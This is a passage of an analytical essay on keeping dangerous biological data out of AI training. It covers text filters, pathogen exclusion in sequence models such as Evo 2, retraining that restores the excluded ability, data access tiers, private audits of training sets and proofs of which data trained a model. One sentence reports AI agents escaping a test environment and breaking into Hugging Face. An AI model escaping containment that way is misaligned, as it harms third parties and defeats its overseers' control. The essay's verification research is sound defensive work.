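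O'Brien and colleagues list statements by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic about filtering harmful content, including Google's report on its open-weight Gemma 3 models and the system card for Claude Opus 4. They say none of these documents gives precise details of what the company removed, how much it removed, what method it used, or how it judged the result. Rathi and Radford wrote in February 2026 that most frontier developers use some basic filtering for safety, citing OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini among other sources.

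Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune, speaking of AI companies filtering their training data, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." She attributed the secrecy to competition and the fear of copyright lawsuits, since describing a filter in detail also reveals something about the training data. EleutherAI gives the same two reasons why there was no public research on the subject for so long.

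The secrecy hurts the companies themselves. If several of them already filter, they may be closer to cooperation than any of them can tell, and each may overestimate what it would lose by filtering more than its rivals. A company could publish the share of documents it removed and the scores of a small model trained with and without the filter, without revealing much about its sources. Competitors and governments could compare these figures, though they would not prove that the company used the same filter on its main model.

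### Where exclusion is worth its cost

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models near the frontier, because their developers have no other safeguard that survives retraining and the measured loss of general ability is close to zero. The filter should cover dual-use biology of the kind that O'Brien and colleagues removed, such as methods for altering viruses and making them more infectious, as well as explicit writing about weapons. Wei's account suggests that removing only the explicit writing would do little. Some virologists would lose a useful free tool, but most of them could give the model the papers they need or use a closed model that a company offers to vetted scientists. The benefit will arrive slowly, as the unfiltered models already in circulation become outdated.

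For closed models, a narrow filter is worth having as a second line of defence. It costs very little and keeps working if someone steals the weights, though it probably does not reduce the danger much while the company's monitoring works. Broad exclusion from a closed model is hard to justify unless scientists can get the knowledge another way, through a separate model or a restricted library. Such an arrangement makes broad exclusion much easier to justify, and the main costs are then vetting scientists and securing the full version.

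The two kinds of filter also differ in whether companies need an agreement to adopt them. In the five-developer example, each company gained 20 from its own exclusion, so it would exclude the data without an agreement if doing so cost less than 20. Narrow filtering may already cost less than a company gains from it, which would explain why several companies say they do it. But a company that alone applied broad filtering to a leading general-purpose model could lose its scientific customers to a rival. An agreement would be most useful for broad filtering, where the evidence is also weakest.

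Most of that evidence concerns biology or, in Rathi and Radford's case, ordinary medicine. Only Anthropic's experiment included chemical and nuclear weapons, and it reported a single combined result. Tests on text are also weak evidence about models trained on genetic sequences, where the dangerous material is easier to define. The largest gap is in how filtering works as models grow. EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to study this but lacked the computing power, according to one *Deep Ignorance* co-author. Frontier developers have plenty of computing power and could pay for the study together before any of them promised to exclude data.

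## Leaving pathogen data out of biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Several developers of these models have left data on dangerous viruses out of training, although no contract required them to. Their experience shows how far data exclusion can spread as a custom. Researchers have since tested how easily someone with the missing data can undo the exclusion.

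### How a sequence model differs from a chatbot

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, and a protein is a chain of about twenty kinds of amino acid. A biological model processes these chains much as a language model processes sentences. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute and the chip company NVIDIA released in February 2025, learned by predicting the next nucleotide in a genome. ESM3, from the startup EvolutionaryScale, learned by filling in hidden amino acids. To do this well, a model must learn the patterns evolution has left in the sequences, such as which parts of a protein cannot change without breaking it.

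These models produce sequences and scores. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), Evo 2 was trained on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes and could tell harmless mutations in the breast-cancer gene BRCA1 from potentially harmful ones with over 90 percent accuracy. ESM3 can propose new proteins. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes a fluorescent protein that ESM3's developers made this way, which shares only 58 percent of its sequence with the closest known natural one.

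The concern is that people who already have laboratory skills could use a sequence model to alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or escapes the immune system. A beginner couldn't learn from the model how to grow a virus. Skilled users would still have to make the virus, and companies that sell DNA may screen their orders. Jaime Yassif, writing in 2026 about the work of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, expects biological models to become much easier for non-experts to use as they converge with language models and AI agents.

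### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open leave out

Arc trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi. It kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. Because anyone can download Evo 2, its developers did not want it to spread the ability to design human viruses. Arc also said it had made sure the model would not give useful answers to questions about the excluded pathogens.

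EvolutionaryScale also left data out of ESM3-open, the version of ESM3 it released for download. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, it removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

Leaving viral data out of biological models deprived virologists of a tool they could have used. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that Evo 2 does poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, and that ESM3-open does noticeably worse on tests about viruses than it would have if trained on the viral data. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes two uses of such predictions, both with ESM-2, an older protein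 model. In one, researchers predicted which changes to its spike protein the COVID-19 virus could tolerate. In the other, researchers combined spike sequences with laboratory measurements of antibody evasion and data on how fast past variants had spread, so that the model could estimate the effect of new mutations. Both a health agency assessing a new variant and someone trying to design one would want this information.

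Some virologists have trained their own models. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents one called LucaVirus, and gives biosafety as part of the reason the ESM and Evo models have been of limited use in virology.

### Why developers needed no contract

Viral sequences are much easier to find than dangerous text. Public databases label each sequence with the organism it came from, so a developer can remove most viral sequences by label, without the keyword lists and trained classifiers that text requires. Viral sequences are also a small share of the data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that proteins from human-infecting viruses made up 0.11 percent of the entries in a standard protein database. All viral proteins and their close relatives together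 made up 4.8 percent.

Removing the viral data hardly affects a model's performance on the rest of biology. In the same study, the filtered models predicted non-viral proteins about as well as the unfiltered ones. Most of the uses that Arc advertised for Evo 2, such as interpreting human mutations and designing gene therapies, don't depend on human viruses. The developers gave up little that most of their users wanted, and they avoided the blame that would follow if someone misused a model that anyone can download. As with narrow filtering of text, each developer probably gained more from exclusion than it lost.

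The field's small size also helped, as did having the same people advise several projects. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, worked with her laboratory on the responsible development of Evo 2. She later co-wrote a paper testing the model's data exclusion and another proposing tiers of biological data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University co-wrote both of those papers and the one on Evo 2.

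Most of the field has not adopted this custom, however. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4 percent of biological models that are not language models, compared with 95 percent of frontier language models. Some developers considered the risk and kept the viral data. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model built for viruses. Its developers judged the danger to be low, partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in their training data infect humans. They may well be right, but they did not need agreement from anyone outside the project.

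Even the team behind ESM3 may have changed its approach. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that the team moved to Biohub, a non-profit started by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, and released new protein models there. The model card for the largest language model, Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, describes tests for dangerous abilities before release and a block on sequences from controlled pathogens on Biohub's own website. The block does not affect downloaded copies, and the model card does not say whether the developers excluded viral data from training. If Biohub kept the viral data, the team behind one of the two best-known examples of exclusion has switched to case-by-case assessment.

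### How well the exclusion holds

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retraining undoes the exclusion by training Evo 2 further on genomes of viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses that were not in its training data. It improved more than a copy given extra training on bacteriophages, so the improvement did not come merely from more training.

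The model recovered only weak practical ability after the extra training. The test was to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, although the extra training had included no sequences from that virus. The model scored 0.6, meaning it would rank a variant that escapes above one that doesn't about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The experiment didn't include an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it can't show how much of the lost ability came back.

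In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, reported on protein models they had trained from scratch. The models used the ESM-2 design and came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they compared a model trained on all the data with models trained on filtered data, for the same number of training steps. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

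One test measured how well models predict the effects of mutations by correlating each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. At 650 million the loss was 0.068, and in smaller models it was too small to distinguish from chance. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

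Filtering therefore removed more ability from larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found for text. This is good evidence that the method is selective, but weaker evidence that it protects against any particular virus. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one on which the unfiltered models performed best. The drop for the influenza family was only 0.018. ESM-2 is a relatively weak model for viruses, so there was often little ability to remove, and exclusion might matter more for a stronger model.

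A narrow filter also had much of the effect of a broad one. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many database entries as the narrowest, but increased the models' errors in predicting viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. A developer that wants to spare plant virologists and bacteriophage researchers could exclude only human-infecting viruses and keep more than half of the effect, at least at this size.

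When the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing data, the models regained nearly all of the lost performance. This cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token of training data), the added training took at most about 0.4 percent of the computation used to train that model originally. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown this.

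Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the text filter of O'Brien and colleagues would cost about the same, less than $100, but the text needed is harder to assemble than the relevant protein sequences, most of which are already sorted by virus in public databases. Leaving those sequences out of an open-weight model still prevents casual misuse, but it won't stop someone who knows how to train models.

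Maiwald and colleagues measured how well models predict viral proteins, which is only loosely related to how much the models could help someone do harm. They trained each model only once and used a single design. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. One of their results gives some support for controlling the data. When they removed only some families of virus from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and no others, which suggests that a model needs data on a family to become good at it. If nobody can get that data, a model should remain poor at that family.

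### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling dangerous data before AI developers can get it. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn from it. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | Data covered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
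| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences, protein sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with download limits and a log of who took what |
| BDL-2 | Data linking viruses that could cause animal pandemics to traits such as which species they infect, whether they can cross to humans, and how well they evade detection | Only people with an accredited identity, who also need a hardware key |
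| BDL-3 | Data linking viruses likely to infect humans to how easily they spread, how sick they make people, and how they resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the intended use, and work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potentially pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, and the strictest monitoring inside a secure environment |

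Health researchers call this kind of secure environment a trusted research environment. Scientists send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and only results that someone has checked may leave. Researchers in England already study health records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid taking the trained model's weights out, so nobody could release the model openly. They acknowledge that existing environments have not handled very large AI training runs.

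The controls would apply only to newly created data. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal. The US Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants, unlike much existing US policy on dangerous research.

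The tiers depend on an explicit assumption by Bloomfield and colleagues that the most dangerous abilities will come from functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does. They expect this because it is hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will behave in a body. But some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If models can learn enough from sequences, most of the danger will come from data that the proposal puts in BDL-1, and the scheme will need revision. Maiwald and colleagues tested only the removal of sequences, so their results don't show which kind of data is more dangerous.

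### What counts as pathogen data

If several developers promised to exclude pathogen data, Arc could say it had kept the promise even though it trained Evo 2 on bacteriophage data. EvolutionaryScale removed viruses more generally, along with some proteins from other dangerous organisms. A third developer could remove either 0.11 percent or 4.8 percent of a protein database and accurately say it had excluded viral data.

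An auditor who defines the excluded pathogen data more broadly than the developer does will accuse an honest developer of cheating. Differing definitions also let a developer that does cheat present the violation as a disagreement about what the exclusion covers.

Developers now decide on their own which data to exclude. Bloomfield and colleagues object to this and want a public process to decide which data is most open to misuse. Pannu, one of the co-authors, made the same complaint in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Without expert-backed guidance, she said, some frontier developers "make their best guess and voluntarily exclude viral data from training." Developers of text models have had some help. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio says in its *2025 in Review* that it gave frontier developers lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering training data. Shared lists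 make developers' definitions more alike, but outsiders can't judge a company against a list they haven't seen.

The data levels would be a better starting point because they are public and specific. BDL-1 is nearly precise enough for a computer to apply, and it is close to what Arc excluded from Evo 2. An agreement would still have to settle awkward cases, such as whether a developer may train on the remnants of ancient retroviruses in the human genome.

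The higher levels are much vaguer. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize existing US policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, since people will answer differently. Yet they define their own levels by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They accept that somebody still has to specify the viral families, types of data and quantities at each level.

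The tiers fall short of what an exclusion agreement would need in two other ways. They cover only viruses, so data on anthrax bacteria or the poison ricin would fall into BDL-0. ESM3-open's developers, by contrast, removed some proteins of listed organisms that are not viruses. The tiers also cover only new data, which makes sense for a rule about publishing but not for one about training. A developer can easily leave a public virus database out of its training set, even though nobody can remove that database from the internet. An agreement could therefore use the tiers' definitions but apply them to existing data as well.

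### Vaccines, unequal access and data already public

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a blog post from March 2026, applies the proposal to the start of the pandemic. According to the post, much of the early research measured how the spike protein attaches to human cells and how mutations help it evade antibodies, so the data would probably have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Researchers shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

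Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The post acknowledges this but gives reason to doubt that it would work in time, because a panel would have had to decide in January, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. That objection seems right, and the remedy is probably to keep data on a newly discovered human virus open unless the panel decides to restrict it. This would carry some risk, but a delay in sharing data on a spreading virus could lead to many deaths.

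Some scientists would find it harder to get data than others. Secure environments are expensive, and the hardware for confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while a program processes it, is not widely available to academics. Committees can also be slow or arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues note that scientists have waited months for access to human genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), often with no practical way to appeal. They want guaranteed deadlines, a neutral body to hear appeals, and public money for a shared platform that small laboratories could use. This would help American laboratories. Beyond the United States, Bloomfield and colleagues mainly hope that other countries will adopt similar rules. That would stop people from moving their work to avoid the controls, but it would not pay for a platform in a poorer country.

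Others object that the whole approach gives too much weight to danger. Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, call a policy built around reducing risk reactive, and want governments to also actively promote the benefits, including through targeted investment. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the tiers could help research, because common standards would make data easier to combine. They also argue that developers can release more models openly if attackers cannot get the data needed to retrain them.

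Finally, much of the data is already public. Yassif agrees that trying to remove it would probably be futile and could harm public health, but argues that most of the data for future biological models does not exist yet. This argument is good for large new sets of functional measurements, which are expensive to produce, but much weaker for sequences. Maiwald and colleagues used public data to restore abilities their models had lost, and restricting new sequences will not prevent that. If controls on new data do much good, it will probably be at BDL-3 and BDL-4.

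### Who has adopted the tiers

No government, funder or developer appears to have adopted the data levels as of early October 2026. Maiwald and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the levels, still described them that month as a proposal. The general idea has wider support. More than 100 researchers signed a broader statement on AI and biosecurity after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios mistakenly reported that they had endorsed the data levels. Yassif, who signed the statement, says it calls for a wide range of technical and policy measures, and that how broad the controls on data should be is still an open question.

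CEPI, which funds vaccine development, is working on managed access for its AI projects, and NTI has published a framework for tiered access to biological models. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes a separate managed-access system for American biological data, partly because the data is now scattered and hard to combine. At the same time, the US government wants more biological data for AI. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, by a US commission on biotechnology, calls such data especially important for realising AI's potential.

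Developers could start using the definitions without waiting for a law. A company that excludes viral data could say whether it removed everything in BDL-1 or only data on human-infecting viruses, which would at least let others compare its choice with their own. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that if Congress is slow, the NIH could write a first version of the rules for the scientists it funds, as it did for genetic engineering in the 1970s.

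## Searching a private training set for forbidden material

A company that says exactly which data it excluded still has to convince its rivals that it did so. A verifier has three questions to answer:

- Is the data set that the developer declares free of the excluded material?
- Did that data set produce the model?
- Did the developer do any further training that it did not declare?

An honest answer to one question doesn't settle the others, since a developer could declare a clean data set and train on a different one. Developers don't let outsiders read their training data, which may contain personal information and trade secrets. This makes it hard to check whether the declared data is clean, which otherwise looks like the easiest question to answer because it only takes a search.

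### A search of documents the evaluator never sees

EleutherAI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested a way around this. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, the aim was to find out whether an evaluator could check a data set for dangerous biological knowledge without direct access to the text.

EleutherAI played the developer and kept the documents on its own machines. The evaluator used mock data to write and test a search program. This data had the same structure as the real data but invented contents. The evaluator sent the program to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes. After approval, the program ran on the hidden documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

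The collection held over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had supplied a private set with a lot of material on three fairly harmless stand-ins for real threats: *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium common in basic research; the influenza virus; and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless in most adults. The program flagged roughly 60 documents using TF-IDF, a standard keyword method that gives a word more weight if it occurs often in one document and rarely in the others.

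| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the collection flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| influenza | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| RSV | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search flags. The influenza query flagged 0.03 percent of the collection, or about 60 documents. At a precision of 0.21, about 13 were relevant and 47 were false alarms. A recall of 0.57 means the collection contained about 22 relevant documents, so the search missed nine or ten. These counts are rough. The shares flagged by the three queries add up to about 140 documents, so either the queries overlapped a lot or the published total of 60 refers to a single query. The query for "subtilis" did best, probably because the name has few written variants.

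### What it means to find nothing

EleutherAI only wanted to know whether the data contained material on the organisms. Low recall matters little for that purpose if the search misses documents at random. If it has a 57 percent chance of finding each relevant document, it will miss a single document 43 percent of the time, but it will miss all five documents in a data set that contains five only 1.5 percent of the time (0.43⁵).

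But the misses followed a pattern, and many of the overlooked documents were about the products and reagents that laboratories buy. A search that is bad at recognising one type of document can miss every document of that type, however many there are, and a developer that wanted to cheat would keep that type.

A yes-or-no answer is also the wrong one for a frontier developer, because even a good filter misses some documents and the answer would almost always be yes. An exclusion agreement would have to set a limit on how much may remain, and the verifier would have to estimate the amount:

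relevant documents = documents flagged × precision ÷ recall.

For influenza, this gives 60 × 0.21 ÷ 0.57, or about 22. If recall were 0.3, the same search result would imply 42. The verifier can measure precision by reading a sample of the flagged documents. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on documents the search did not find. EleutherAI could calculate it only because it already knew which documents were relevant, which nobody knows in a real audit.

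EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure how well their search works before they run it on hidden data. This is sensible, but the results may not carry over to that data. When Anthropic tested its filters, a combination that performed well on synthetic documents failed on real training data.

A verifier could instead read a random sample of the documents that the search did not flag. If 30,000 of them contain nothing relevant, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 10,000 unflagged documents do. In a data set of a billion documents, that could still mean up to about 100,000 relevant ones. It is probably more useful to plant a few hundred known examples in a copy of the data and count how many the search finds, though this measures recall properly only if the planted documents resemble those a developer might have left in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls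 for independent teams to try to fool verification systems, and here such a team could translate or paraphrase dangerous text before hiding it.

### How to search better

One improvement is semantic search, which compares the meaning of texts instead of their words, so a query for influenza can find a page that mentions only "H5N1". EleutherAI considered it but did not test it, because the project was about the procedure, not the quality of the search.

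Another option is to use the kind of filter developers use. The keyword screen in *Deep Ignorance* missed very few relevant papers in a test, so the poor recall in the EleutherAI demonstration probably comes mostly from its very simple queries. O'Brien and colleagues report that their whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors. A data set thirty times as large would take about 45 days on the same processors. Each document can be checked separately, so using more processors would shorten the run.

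However, a verifier can't simply copy a developer's filter. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, since deleting a harmless document does a developer little harm. A verifier that treated every flagged document as a violation would accuse honest companies. O'Brien and colleagues mention that extra stages can make a filter more precise, so a large language model could review whatever the classifier flags, and human experts could read a sample of the documents that remain flagged. EleutherAI suggests that a developer might release a few documents to the evaluator for this purpose.

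The verifier's search must also differ from the developer's. If a company cleans its data with a classifier and the verifier runs the same classifier at the same threshold, the verifier will find nothing, no matter how much the classifier missed. Two independently built searches are less likely to miss the same material.

### The developer's part in the result

In the EleutherAI demonstration, the developer chose the data, approved the query and looked at the results before anyone else did. A dishonest developer could have cheated at any of these steps. EleutherAI acknowledges that evaluators need to know the search ran as specified and on the "data promised for analysis". Proving that the model was trained on the searched data is a separate problem, which requires evidence from the training run.

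A developer can't easily give up reviewing the evaluator's search program, because an unreviewed program with free access to the data could copy it out. But the developer also learns from the review what the evaluator is looking for. It could then delete or reword the matching documents before the search runs, unless it has already committed to the exact contents of the data set.

Developers have similar control over other kinds of audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information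 from their report.

Goyal and colleagues also simulated a developer that sometimes answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive in catching this. Their experiment used small classifiers, not data sets, so it is only suggestive here. But a developer could cheat in much the same way by running an approved search on the wrong documents, and a verifier that sees only a summary would have little chance of noticing.

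### Keeping the search terms secret too

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons for a verifier to keep its tests secret. A developer that knows the tests can prepare for them specifically, and a test about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Both reasons also apply to a list of search terms. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use the term "mutual privacy" for arrangements that protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's.

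OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic tried such an arrangement in 2024, with a model instead of a training set, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic contributed GPT-2, an old public model, to stand in for its own models. AISI contributed five rows of a biology data set called CAMEL-bio to stand in for its confidential tests. Both also provided mock versions, which a researcher used to write the evaluation program. Staff on both sides then reviewed and signed all the code. The model and the questions went over encrypted connections to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. The program ran there, the researcher who had started it received the results, and the enclave shut down and erased what was left.

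Each organisation thus learned what the program would do without seeing the other's data. The protection was incomplete, because the researcher could see the full design of the model, which a company would normally want to hide. Approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computation.

Harack considers this approach ready for use "at scale today" and says developers could use such technology to show that their training data contains no dangerous knowledge. The pilot doesn't support claims that strong. It showed that two organisations can agree on a program and run it on assets that neither hands to the other, but the assets were tiny and not secret, and nobody searched any training data. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) says the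 2024 test did not achieve its central goal of having two organisations protect assets that were actually confidential.

A second pilot came closer in August 2026. The auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts.

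*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that remained unsolved. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and the evaluators could not inspect all of it. They also relied on Google's own services to confirm which software the enclave was running. AVERI accepted the setup knowing that it could not inspect all the code. That was reasonable for a test that both sides wanted to succeed, but a rival checking whether Google had kept a promise would have less reason to accept it.

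One technique from this work would be especially useful for searching training data. It lets either side hide parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. A verifier could use this to conceal its search terms while the developer confirmed that the program couldn't copy the data. The developer would still need to limit the output to something like a few counts, because a long "summary" from a secret program could contain whole documents.

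Scale may be less of an obstacle to searching training data than to testing models. Trask, Messing and colleagues expect that evaluations of the largest models will need many linked processors, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of communication between such processors could leak information. A text search can avoid most of that problem because separate machines can search separate documents. The slow part would be the human work, since legal agreements, code review and coordination took more effort than the computing in both pilots.

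### What developers could tell evaluators

A verifier would need a less elaborate search if developers disclosed more to begin with. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out three levels of disclosure about training data:

| Level | What the developer tells outside evaluators |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Which topics and sources it excluded, and which dual-use topics it kept |
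| Substantial | What share of the data is dual-use, how common dual-use topics are in each language and type of data, and an estimate of how much dual-use data got past the filters |
| Comprehensive | The detailed make-up of the data and how the company selected and filtered it, with controlled searches of the data set |

No frontier company appears to have gone beyond the minimal level. Charnock and colleagues also propose overall access levels for evaluators. The middle level, which they regard as the current state of the art, includes no more information about training data than the lowest. However, they think companies could manage the risks of substantial disclosure. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should already receive information about training data where it is relevant to the risk, though Charnock and colleagues think the code leaves room for disagreement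 about how much.

The most useful item on the list for an exclusion agreement is the estimate of what got past the filters, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a filter removes a million relevant documents. If its recall is 98 percent, about 20,000 remain, but if its recall is 90 percent, about 111,000 do. A company that believed its recall was 98 percent when it was 90 would understate the remainder by a factor of more than five, even if it had no intention to deceive. Before relying on the estimate, evaluators should ask how the company measured recall and on what kind of documents.

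They would also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A week is very little time to write a search, test it on mock data, get the developer's approval and repeat the process when the first query misses many of the documents.

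## Proving which data produced a model

Searching a data set for dangerous material is useful only if the developer trained its model on that data set. The most direct check would be to repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a method that needs less computing power, in which a verifier repeats a few parts of the run and tests the rest for traces of the declared data. The method works well against a developer that invents its records, but much less well against one that trains on a little extra data without declaring it, which is the obvious way to cheat on an exclusion agreement.

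### The claim and the training record

The developer claims that it produced a set of weights by training on a particular data set. A sound protocol will, with high probability, accept a true claim and reject a false one, whatever false record the developer can feasibly construct. Choi and colleagues offer a collection of tests aimed at a developer that would cheat only if it expected to go undetected, but they don't prove that their protocol meets this standard.

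The developer supports its claim with a training record, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved during training). Developers already save checkpoints during large runs. A segment is the training between two consecutive checkpoints.

A dishonest developer could fill the record with checkpoints that no training run would produce. It could also look for a harmless data set that actually produces the same final weights. This would be trivial if it could choose the starting weights freely, because it could claim that training began with the finished model and changed almost nothing. Alternatively, it could write artificial training examples, or reorder real ones, so that each step moves the weights where it wants them.

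### Tying the run to one data set

Choi and colleagues block these tricks with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a given string. The developer hashes every document, joins the results, adds a number r of its own choosing, and hashes the whole again:

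s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r).

H is the hash function and d₁ to dₐ are the documents. Standard software uses the result, s, as the seed to generate the random starting weights and the order of the documents. The number r is included only so that the developer can run several experiments on the same data.

If the developer later removes one virology paper from the declared data set, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the entire order of the training examples. The declared order then no longer fits the saved checkpoints. The developer also can't design examples to steer the training, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when an example comes up. Handing over the hashes before an audit also prevents the developer from quietly deleting documents after it has seen the verifier's search terms.

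These arguments are informal in places. Choi and colleagues only sketch why a random start is very unlikely to lead to weights chosen in advance. They also note that someone might invent examples that steer a model from almost any weights, though no known method does this.

### Repeating segments and testing for recent overfitting

To check a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start (A), trains on the declared data, and compares its own result (B′) with the declared checkpoint at the end (B). The mismatch is the distance between the two results relative to how far the weights moved:

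mismatch = |B′ − B| ÷ ½(|B′ − A| + |B − A|).

This test is too expensive for every segment, so the method also needs a cheap one. A model that has just trained on a document predicts it slightly better than similar text it has never seen, an effect known as overfitting. If "loss" measures how badly a model predicts a text, the amount of overfitting to one document is

M = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document.

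The verifier calculates M for a sample of documents at the checkpoints before and after a segment. If the model trained on a document in that segment, the document's M should jump and then decline slowly as training continues. If the declared data and order are correct, well over half of the sampled documents show a bigger jump than the median document in the whole data set. If either is false, only about half do.

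Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used three Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, whose developer, EleutherAI, published the exact order of the training data. Sampling 1 percent of the documents was usually enough to see the effect. The effect was clearer in larger models, and in the smallest one it was hard to see near the end of training.

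The full protocol combines these tests:

1. The verifier checks that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. It recalculates the seed from the hashes and rejects the record if the starting weights don't match.
3. For every segment, it runs the overfitting test on about 1 percent of the documents. It also checks that the loss on held-out text changes smoothly and that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
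4. It repeats the training for every suspicious segment and for some others chosen at random.
5. It accepts the record if every repeated segment ends close enough to the declared checkpoint.

The tests that don't repeat any training take about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training. They require four sets of predictions, each on 1 percent of the data, and a prediction takes about a third as much compute as a training update (4 × 0.01 ÷ 3 = 0.013). The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so repeating just one would add another 5.6 percent.

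### Which kinds of cheating the tests caught

| Cheating | What the developer does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the early checkpoints of one run to the late ones of another, hiding how the second began | A jump in the weights, and no overfitting to the data declared before the join |
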